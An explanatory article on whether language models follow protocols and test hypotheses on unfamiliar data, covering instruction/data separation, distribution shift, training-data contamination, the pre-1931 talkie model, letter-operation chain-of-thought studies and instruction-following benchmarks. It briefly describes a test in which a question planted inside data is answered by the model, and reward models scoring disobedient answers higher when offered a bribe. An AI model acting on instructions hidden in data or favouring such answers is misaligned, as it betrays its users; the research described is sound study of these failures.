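# Can AI systems test hypotheses on unfamiliar data, and do they still follow instructions there?

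## What it means to follow a protocol on unfamiliar data

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large but limited collection of writing, called its training data, and most requests people make resemble something in that collection. Researchers call inputs that differ systematically from the training data *out-of-distribution* data, or unfamiliar data.

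Scientists often work with unfamiliar data, such as unpublished readings from a new instrument or measurements of a compound that behaves unlike related compounds. They have to follow a *protocol*, a stated sequence of steps with rules for what to measure and how to decide, and then accept the conclusion that the measurements support, even if it is unexpected. Experiments ranging from controlled training to real research have tested whether AI models can do both.

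### How an instruction reaches a model

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in long stretches of text, and its internal numbers, called parameters, are adjusted to make the correct token more probable. The pretrained model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions.

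That habit comes from *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here each example pairs an instruction with a good response. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) used a typical dataset of 51,800 entries, each with an instruction, an input to apply it to, and a reference answer written by another model. Many developers then train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and after that on tasks where good answers earn a reward. A *reasoning model* is a language model also trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

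After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed. A scientist types a new protocol and pastes the data below it, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a function g(s, d), where s is a task the model should execute and d is data it should only process. To measure how well a real model separates the two, the paper takes a short extra request x and compares g(s + x, d) with g(s, x + d), where the plus sign means joining the texts. A program that just joins its two arguments gives the same output both times, so it doesn't separate them at all. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered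 the question instead of treating it as part of the text to classify.

Zverev and colleagues explain in their later paper, *ASIDE*, that a conventional model gives a token the same initial representation whether it belongs to the instruction or to the data, so the model has to infer the token's role from context. Developers add markers and explanatory wording, but these are also tokens in the same stream. The paper's remedy is to rotate the representation of every data token by a fixed amount, which makes the role visible from the start. For example, a file of laboratory readings might have the column heading "high = positive", left there by the instrument's manufacturer. A technician whose protocol has a different rule ignores the heading, but a conventional model has to work out from context that it should do the same.

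### Kinds of unfamiliarity

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, sort the ways in which test data can differ from training data with one line of probability. Let x be an input and y the right output for it. Then

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) describes which inputs occur and p(y | x) describes how the right output depends on the input. Either factor can change, or both.

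*Covariate shift* occurs when only p(x) changes, so the inputs are new but the rule relating them to outputs stays the same. For example, a model trained to judge reviews of existing products might be given reviews of one released last week, in which praise is expressed the same way. When only p(y | x) changes, familiar inputs require different outputs, which Hupkes and colleagues call *label shift*. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for a mascara. Inputs can also combine familiar parts in new ways, and handling these correctly is called *compositional generalisation*. In the formal scheme, this usually counts as covariate shift, because the rule for combining the parts stays the same.

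For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts the goal, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule as part of the distribution. A model can therefore look robust on inputs like its training data and still fail when asked to do something different with them.

If a model was trained to give one answer to an input and a test requires a different one, it is unclear why the old answer should count as a mistake. Hupkes and colleagues note this problem and a common solution, which is to add an indicator of the new task to the input. A written instruction is one such indicator. Once the prompt contains the sentence "in this test, a falling reading is positive", the old answer is wrong. If no instruction states the new rule, the test is fair only if the model can infer the rule from the data.

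Many experiments therefore use an *altered variant*, which is a copy of a familiar task, picture or law with one rule or feature changed. Researchers often call such a copy counterfactual.

### Why unfamiliarity is hard to prove

Researchers have to know what a model was trained on to show that a test is unfamiliar to it, and for most leading models nobody outside the developer knows this. Hupkes and colleagues use the term *assumed shift* for studies that assume the test data differ from the training data without checking, often because the researchers had no access to the training data.

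*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. Training data was among the topics they disclosed least about, and no company adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but in March 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find none from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*). The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce such duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California has had a disclosure law since January 2026, but it requires only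 a "high-level summary" of the datasets (Mondaq, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*).

Even full compliance would probably not settle the matter. A summary lists sources and sizes, but the researcher needs to know whether those sources contain a particular puzzle or a reworded version of it, and reworded versions are common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same logic as a test question but different wording. Every problem in one well-known set of programming exercises had at least one such duplicate. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates.

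One way to ensure that data is new to a model is to train the model oneself. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model on simple machine-written stories, which should contain essentially no typing errors, and then tests it on stories with errors added. It is unclear whether the small model's failures would carry over to a model thousands of times larger. *OODBench* (2026) instead argues by analogy from open models to closed ones. It finds, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of open models have no more than 5% overlap with a chosen set of unusual images, and it bases its case about closed models on that finding. This inference depends on the assumption that closed developers gather data much as open ones do. A researcher can also invent a new rule after a model's training has ended, though the rule's format and components may already be familiar to the model.

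### Testing a hypothesis

In an invented example, a laboratory suspects that a lake contains a certain pollutant. A technician measures the glow of a dye, adds lake water, waits ten minutes and measures again. In most tests of this kind, a rising reading means a positive result. But this pollutant dims the dye, so under this protocol a sample is positive if its reading falls by 10 units or more. The laboratory reports pollution if at least three of six samples are positive.

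*Validation* means testing a stated hypothesis against data that could refute it. For the lake it goes like this:

1. Derive a prediction. If the pollutant is there, at least three of the six samples will lose 10 units or more.
2. Choose a test that could fail. Clean water has to be able to give a different result.
3. Run the test as written and record every reading.
4. Read the result by the rule in the protocol, which the laboratory fixed before it saw the data.
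5. Revise. If the prediction fails, drop the hypothesis or change it. A changed hypothesis needs a new prediction and fresh data, because data that shaped an idea cannot also put it at risk.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but skipping it risks running a test that provides no evidence. The odds on a hypothesis after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the odds of pollution start at 1 to 4. If polluted lakes give three or more positives 90% of the time and clean lakes do so 10% of the time, the ratio is 9, and that result moves the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. If clean lakes also give three or more positives 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, however carefully the technician works.

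The odds before the test express a *prior*. A language model's prior is the probability it assigns, based on its training, before it uses the evidence it is given. A prior can enter this protocol in two places. The model may assign a high probability to lakes being clean, which is a legitimate starting point that evidence can then shift. It may also assign a high probability to a rising reading meaning "positive", but that should not affect the calculation because the protocol has already defined the word.

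The lake protocol comes with a hypothesis to test. In *discovery*, the investigator is given no candidate hypotheses and has to find the right one as well as test it. The six lake samples are also a fixed set of observations, whereas in *adaptive experimentation* the investigator chooses each experiment based on earlier results, for instance by taking the next sample closer to a suspicious inlet.

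### Three ways to get it wrong

Here are six invented samples, with the verdicts that four different ways of working would produce.

| Sample | Before | After | Change | Rule as written | Familiar rule throughout | Familiar rule from D on | One slip, at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | −20 | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| B | 42 | 61 | +19 | negative | positive | negative | negative |
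| C | 55 | 41 | −14 | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| D | 47 | 25 | −22 | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| E | 52 | 75 | +23 | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| F | 60 | 63 | +3 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| Positives | | | | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Report pollution? | | | | yes | no | yes | no |

*Misreading* means misunderstanding the instruction. A model might take "positive if its reading falls by 10 units or more" to mean that the reading falls in a range 10 units or more above the starting value. It would then apply the familiar rule consistently and call the lake clean. People misread instructions too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand the wording of the question.

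In an *execution failure*, the model answers questions about the rule correctly but does not carry it out. It may slip once, as in the subtraction at sample C, or it may apply the familiar rule to every sample even though it can recite the correct one. Psychologists call a similar pattern goal neglect, which *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes as participants making no attempt to follow a rule they can state. *Inattention and task switching performance* cites one explanation, that the more parts an instruction has, the more those parts compete for limited capacity. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that the architecture of language models separates explaining from doing, but this claim is based on models from mid-2025 and may or may not hold for newer ones.

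The remaining error is *late reversion*. *Reversion* means giving the familiar answer or following the familiar procedure when the instruction or the data calls for another. In late reversion the model starts correctly, for example by getting samples A to C right, and then follows the usual convention from D on. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes a human counterpart, in which a more practised action replaces the intended one, as when someone opens a browser to pay the bills, sees the inbox and ends up answering e-mail. For language models, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports the hypothesis that as a conversation grows, attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens, gives the original instruction less weight relative to everything that came after it.

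Papers on AI agents (models that act over many steps) often call this *drift*. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines its onset as the step d where the run matches some faithful execution of the task before d, but none from d onward. Later steps can still be right by accident, as in Sample F, where a change of +3 counts as negative under either rule.

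### Telling the errors apart

In the last row of the table, the model that reverted halfway correctly reported pollution, while the model that followed the protocol but made one subtraction error did not. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes between reaching the right outcome and following the instructed procedure, and a score based on final answers measures only the outcome. So the experimenter needs a verdict for each sample, and preferably the working behind it, which together make late reversion fairly easy to spot.

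Misreading and wholesale execution failure are harder to tell apart, since both can produce the same column. The experimenter can separate them with a *comprehension check*, which asks about the rule before the model acts, as *ICLWorld* (2026) does with multiple-choice questions, and then compares the answer with the matching run. If the run is wrong, a wrong answer suggests misreading and a right answer suggests execution failure. The question should make the model use the rule ("a reading goes from 80 to 55; what do you record?"), because a model can repeat the wording of a rule it has misread. The check may also remind the model of the rule and so improve the run. Running some trials without the check measures this effect.

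A comprehension check does not show whether the familiar rule caused a model's failure. To find out, researchers use a *paired design*, testing the same model on a familiar and an altered version of one task so they can attribute any difference to the change. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) keeps the input fixed and varies the instruction, with one standard and one non-standard version. In the lake example, the model would get the same six pairs of readings twice, once with "positive if it rises" and once with "positive if it falls". A model that fails both times may be bad at subtraction. If it succeeds with the usual rule but gives the same verdicts under the reversed one, it has fallen back on its prior. Samples A to E, but not F, also help distinguish reversion from guessing, because their verdicts are opposite under the two rules. Under the reversed rule, guessing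 would get about half of these five right, while consistent reversion would get none.

The comparison is fair only if the two versions are otherwise equally hard, but altered versions are often harder because they are longer or more awkwardly worded. *Absurd World* (2026) keeps its tasks small and fully specified for a related reason, so that a failure is a failure to execute the rule. One can also add a version that is just as new but conflicts with no familiar convention, such as "write *blue* if the reading falls by 10 units or more, otherwise write *green*". If a model gets this version right but fails when the word is "positive", it can do the arithmetic and apply a new rule, so the failure comes from the convention attached to the word.

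## Models trained only on old or artificial text

Two teams trained their own models so that they would know what data the models had seen. One trained a large model on English text from before 1931 and gave it a programming test. The other trained models only on strings of letters and then changed the problems.

### A model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose this cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Other groups have built similar models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918 and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

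Neither Python nor the digital computer existed in 1930, so programming in Python should be unfamiliar to talkie. Levine and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and describes what it should do. The model writes the function, and a program checks it by running it. The researchers included randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, since talkie could not have learned the language anywhere else. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and was counted as solving it if at least one worked.

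They ran this on a series of models trained with increasing amounts of computation, and compared each with a "modern" model of the same architecture trained on web text, which includes code. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the team's page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists a modern model that was also trained with the same amount of computation. The chart of results goes up to 25% of problems solved. The models trained on old text do far worse than the modern ones, but their scores rise slowly and steadily with training computation.

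Allowing a hundred attempts makes this test lenient, because a model can "solve" a problem that it nearly always gets wrong. If a model writes a correct program with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is 63% for p = 1%.

The twin is also an imperfect control because old text differs from web text in quality as well as date. Software transcribes old text from scanned pages and makes many errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcripts reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcripts of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Transcription errors, rather than the 1930 cutoff, may therefore cause part of talkie's general weakness, but they can hardly explain most of the gap in Python.

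### The cipher

In talkie's most interesting success, the problem included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. If the letters are numbered from 0 (a) to 25 (z), the encoding is

n → (n + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so that the alphabet starts again after z. For example, y is number 24. Adding 5 gives 29, the remainder is 3, and the encoded letter is d. talkie wrote the same line with a minus sign in place of the plus. Starting from d, this gives 3 − 5 = −2, which Python's remainder rule turns into 24, and y comes back.

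Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They also report that every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. The cipher program was the second kind. Talkie may have connected "decode" with undoing and undoing with subtraction, which it could have learned from old books. But a model that copies the nearest line with occasional random changes might also produce the minus sign at least once in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the minus sign appeared compared with other one-character changes. A cipher that multiplies each letter's number by 5 would be a harder test, because decoding it requires multiplying by 21 rather than changing a sign.

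The short programs show that a model can learn enough of an unknown notation from a prompt to write something that runs, but not that it can plan a program of several steps. They also provide little evidence about reversion, since talkie had no old Python habits to revert to.

Sloan (2026) was more sceptical in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*. He wrote that a smart person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, but that talkie shows a language model trained on text from that time can't, "not really". He added that the published tests leave much unexplored. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because talkie saw only a few examples and couldn't run its code, whereas a person would have lessons and practice.

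In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, later fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of software repair and tested it on 446 real software faults. It fixed 4.48% of them on average over five runs, while its web-trained twin fixed 5.75% after the same fine-tuning. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs, so training on century-old text seems to be only a small disadvantage once a model has seen this much code. But both scores are so low that there was hardly room for a large gap, and after 100,000 examples the task is no longer unfamiliar.

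Sloan also tested talkie on a past discovery. In the late 1930s Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits can represent the logic of George Boole, which became a foundation of computing. Sloan asked talkie whether there might be any correspondence between electric circuits and Boole's logic, and it replied that it thought not. He called the test unfair because nobody has trained talkie to work through a problem at length. It was also a single question, whereas the Python test allowed 100 attempts. But the question named both circuits and Boole's logic, so talkie only had to recognise a hypothesis that someone else had proposed.

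### Later text and a modern judge

Levine and colleagues' corpus contains some modern text, although they describe models like talkie as free of contamination by construction. Some modern documents are misdated, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. The team trained a classifier to find anachronistic phrases and removed the documents it flagged. Even so, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

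To measure leakage, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built their own period model, TypewriterLM, and questioned several such models about historical events. talkie's chat version gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5% of events up to 1930. For the 1,025 later events, the figure was 0.0%, or 0.9% under a looser criterion that ignored the year. The low figures for later events are fairly reassuring because the chat version could recall many of the earlier ones. The base model (the version before any chat training) recalled only 2.9% of the earlier events, so its failure to recall later ones is weak evidence against leakage. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that their sources had dated by the first issue.

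A stray article about Roosevelt in the training data wouldn't affect the Python test the way a programming manual would. talkie's poor scores suggest that little code got in. Outsiders couldn't check the corpus directly when the model came out because the team had not released it (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

Modern influence also entered when the team turned talkie into a chat model. They first fine-tuned it on pairs of instructions and responses taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Then they had it answer invented requests, used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the answers, and trained talkie to produce answers like those the judge preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine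 and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in bulleted lists afterwards.

So the base model is the cleaner subject for tests of learning from unfamiliar data, while the chat version learned to follow instructions partly from a modern teacher. The chat version still follows instructions poorly. Luo and colleagues tested it on 263 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, and it followed 22.6% of the instructions under strict scoring. If talkie failed to carry out a long protocol, the cause might be this general weakness rather than the unfamiliar subject.

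Old text can also be unfamiliar data for modern models. Luo and colleagues used questions in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in 1800s prose. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 66.2% on the modern wording and 54.0% on the old. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, so the rewritten questions were probably not simply harder. talkie's score barely changed. Both versions described everyday events, so about 12 points of Qwen's score seem to have depended on the writing style.

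*Chronologic* (2026) gives a similar result for filling gaps in period texts. When the experimenters compare the probabilities that models assign to the possible answers, models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than chance, apparently because they assign a higher probability to a modern-sounding wrong answer than to the authentic one. talkie's base model does best on this measure. But when models have to write the answer, the large modern model Kimi K3 scores 85.7 on gap-filling and talkie's chat version scores 6.3. Size and broad training data can evidently make up for training mainly on recent text, at least on old texts that the large model may have seen.

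### Two operations on letters

talkie's builders know roughly what is in its corpus. For a model trained on artificial text they can know exactly. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used such models to study the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. They wanted to know whether a model that has learned to write correct steps can use them on problems that differ from its training problems.

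Their problems consist of a short string of letters followed by operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write NCCY as the intermediate step, note that F2 remains, and answer CCYN. The prompt doesn't define F1 or F2 in words, so the model has to learn what they do from training examples.

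The model got every step and every answer right on the kinds of problem it had trained on. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on other combinations, and in some tests they added F3, which reverses the string.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F2 F3, F3 F2, F2 F2 | F3 F3 | 100% | 9.19% |
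| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the model has seen F2 in both positions, yet it carries out the first F2 perfectly and fails at the second. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the most similar sequence from training. The 0.01% it gets right is probably luck, because the wrong operation sometimes produces the right answer. For example, F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA. There are 26 such strings among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%.

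The perfect answers in the third row don't by themselves show that the model generalised, because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. The model could follow the order it had learned, ignore the one in the prompt and still be right every time. The order does matter for F2 and F3, and in the fourth row the model no longer succeeds.

One published failure is a clear case of reversion. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was given the string HUSP and told to apply F1 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then wrote that F2 remained, although the prompt specified F1, and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet and applying it twice restores the original string. It's hard to say whether the model misread the second F1 or failed to execute it, since such a model can explain a rule only by applying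 it.

The paper's fair test uses new pairings of operations the model has already seen in training. The 0% score in its most extreme condition should count for less. There, the model is trained only on F1 and tested on F2, but nothing in its training shows what F2 does, so no learner could answer correctly except by luck.

### Length and format

Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings got 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, it answered with four letters. Results on other lengths improved when the training texts varied more in effective length.

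Changing the number of operations had a similar effect. A model trained to apply F1 twice was asked to apply it once to AABD, which gives NNOQ. It wrote a garbled intermediate string of double length, then answered AABD, the result of applying F1 twice.

To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted a meaningless symbol into the problem, deleted a symbol or replaced one. Accuracy fell as they changed more of the prompt. Insertions lowered it the most, and changes to the letters and operations lowered it more than changes elsewhere. These results are harder to interpret, because deleting or replacing a letter can change the problem itself, and nothing in training shows how to treat a meaningless symbol.

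The paper also offers a mathematical argument, a bound on the error that a model can make on test problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as training data grows

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If every test problem is of a kind absent from training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B, so the bound then rules out no result, not even perfect success. The argument for a "mirage" therefore depends on the experiments.

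### Do larger models do better?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argued that the letter tasks are computation, not reasoning, because reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning a wrong one. His third objection was that the paper he was criticizing never compares its models with people, who also do badly outside their own field.

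The paper's current version partly addresses the concern about size. It reports similar failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. It also covers two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the letter tasks. The table gives the share of problems where the whole output was correct.

| Test after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
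|---|---|---|
| Two operations, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations | 0% | 0.26% |
| New pairing of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the prompt | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The zero for a single operation is especially striking because the models had just mastered problems made of two such operations. But the fine-tuning was heavy and narrow. It used about three million examples (24,000 steps of 128), and in the test of depth every one had two operations. Such training may teach a model that answers come after exactly two steps, and may override more flexible habits from pretraining. So these results show how a large model behaves after narrow fine-tuning, but not how it would handle a written definition of F1 and F2 without fine-tuning, which is closer to the situation of a scientist with a new protocol.

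Goedecke's complaint about computation matters less here, because much of a laboratory protocol is computation in his sense, and a model that can't apply a known operation twice would be of little use for following one. His point about people is unresolved, though it seems likely that someone who had learned both operations could apply just one.

### What a different training changes

Zhao and colleagues found that the failures are easy to repair. When they added examples of the missing kind of problem, amounting to around 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, the model quickly learned to handle it. They regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of problems familiar to the model. But the model may have already learned the operations and only needed a few examples of the new combination, and the experiment is consistent with either explanation.

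Later work supports the idea that models can combine steps if their training encourages it. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) consider a model that learns single steps and then applies them one after another to a problem it has never seen whole. They prove that its error on the whole problem is at most the sum of its single-step errors, multiplied by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of steps. In rough terms, a model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time should get a ten-step problem wrong no more than about 10% of the time. In their experiments with sequence operations and school mathematics, models trained with intermediate steps generalised from short chains to longer ones.

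This depends on each written step containing everything the model needs for the next one. The letter models wrote down the current string and the remaining operation, but the original problem also remained in their context, so they could learn, for instance, that a first F2 is always followed by F1. That may be why they failed where Liang and colleagues' models succeeded, though nobody seems to have compared the two designs directly.

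The training method also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate worked examples. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final outputs. Models trained by imitation overfit the combinations they had seen most often, while models trained by reinforcement learning handled new combinations better.

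However, reinforcement learning seems to need some earlier training on combined problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems of three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them the model did not improve, although it could solve each part on its own. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same with chains of four string operations. Reinforcement learning alone left the model below 3%, while preliminary training on combined problems brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

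Results also vary between models. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings, one of which, like F2, moves the first symbol to the end. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, a small Gemma model improved and two small Qwen models did not, which counts against the claim that only the training distribution matters. Practice at combining skills also doesn't teach missing ones. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on combined tasks did well when the structure of the problems changed, but improved only modestly on problems that needed a skill they had never learned.

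## Whether instruction following learned in one domain carries over to others

Zhao and colleagues' letter models learned their training problems perfectly but failed on closely related ones. Commercial assistants train on a far wider range of instructions, but that range is still a small sample of what people ask. A model could learn from it a general rule, "do what the instruction requires", or a set of behaviors that happen to match that rule on the training examples. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now several generations out of date, but they still show how these possibilities differ.

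### Answers without questions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, took a fine-tuning dataset of 1,030 requests with good responses, replaced every request with an empty string, and trained two pretrained models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on the responses alone. This *response tuning* can teach a model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. Hewitt recalled in a blog post of the same title that he had expected it to produce a nonsense model.

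The researchers then gave the models everyday requests from the AlpacaEval test. Another language model compared each answer with one from a copy that had received the usual fine-tuning, which includes requests. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
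| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems written from titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Hewitt and colleagues explain the second row by proposing that a pretrained model already connects requests with suitable answers. They tested this by comparing the probability of a request's own answer with that of another request's answer. The pretrained Llama 2 gave the right answer the higher probability in 80.4% of pairs, and the normally fine-tuned version in 77.4%. The pretrained model fails to answer because it gives other continuations, such as more questions, a higher probability than any answer. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable, and the connection learned in pretraining selects the right one.

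The results in the lower rows are stranger, because the training answers there have the wrong form for most requests. When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only on 571 poems still explained it in ordinary prose. Only the chess models stuck to their training task, answering almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games nearly always open with one of a few moves.

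To show how small a change is enough, they also wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the untrained Llama 2. Each rule adds to a word's score, and the word's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^score

One rule steadily raises the score for ending the response, from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. Another changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, including lowering the scores of words like "I" and "should" that the model tends to open refusals with. The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already used, which cuts that token's weight by about 78%. None of the rules refers to the request, but responses generated with all three won 24.4% of comparisons.

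A win rate near 23% still means the answers were clearly worse than those of a normally trained model. The judge also favors answers that are good overall, so a seven-step recipe might win even if the user had asked for six steps. Poems and recipes are far apart only as fine-tuning data, since both models' pretraining data included plenty of each, unlike the data for models trained from scratch on restricted text.

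The narrow training also affected the format of answers to unrelated requests. The mathematics dataset marks each final answer with four hash signs and a number, and the model trained on it often ended these answers in the same way, even though it adapted their content to the request.

### What reward models learned instead

Many developers train language models using a *reward model*, which scores answers. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model that learns to judge one kind of instruction can judge another. They built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories, with each shift pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. Six categories contain large changes, such as a new skill, harder instructions, another language or puzzles unlike anything on the web. The other two test for particular mistakes, such as preferring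 human-like errors or relying on a misleading cue like length.

The reward models had to pick which of two responses followed the instruction better, so guessing would give 50%. They did well on the large changes. LLaMA-30B, trained to judge Python programs, was right on 84% of US history questions. When trained on ordinary Python and tested on an altered version of the language, it was 96% as accurate as it could be with direct training on the altered version.

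On the probes, however, reward models often scored disobedient answers higher than obedient ones. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, without using capital letters, but the prompt mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction explicitly called for inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour personas that resemble internet text. They compared the fine-tuned LLaMA-30B's choices with a crude rule of picking the response that was more predictable to the pretrained model. The fine-tuned model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples and with the correct answer on 66%. The difference is small, and the predictable answer was often correct, but the fine-tuned model made many of the same mistakes as the rule. The larger models tested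 shared even more of the rule's mistakes. They were more accurate than smaller models on the large changes but not, on average, on the probes.

It's less clear why this happened. If the models had learned to use predictability as a shortcut from their training data, they should have relied on it most after training on data where it worked best, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Lack of ability is also a poor explanation, since training directly on the test distribution raised accuracy to nearly 100% on most shifts, although that training might have taught the distinction from scratch. A model that judges two finished answers may also behave differently from one that writes its own.

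Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult shifts from their 69 as the GENIES benchmark. They tried seven ways of adapting the model, and even the best performed near or below chance on six of the 15.

### Rules that a program can check

Newer tests focus on exact compliance. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFEval, a 2023 test with about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint on the output, such as its length or format. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint.

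Each constraint comes with a short Python function that checks whether a response meets it. If the prompt requires the word "river" in the third sentence, the function looks for it there and returns true or false. A well-written answer with "river" only in the fourth sentence fails. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions without the first or last line or without formatting marks, such as those for bold type, so that a correct answer doesn't fail because of an introductory phrase. The researchers attached the constraints to 300 prompts, most of them based on real chatbot conversations that had not been made public.

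Models that do well on IFEval can do badly on the newer IFBench. *STAIF* (2026) reports strict scores of 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench for GPT-4.1, and 86.4% and 39.7% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting. IFEval's constraints are well known, and at least one developer has generated training data from them.

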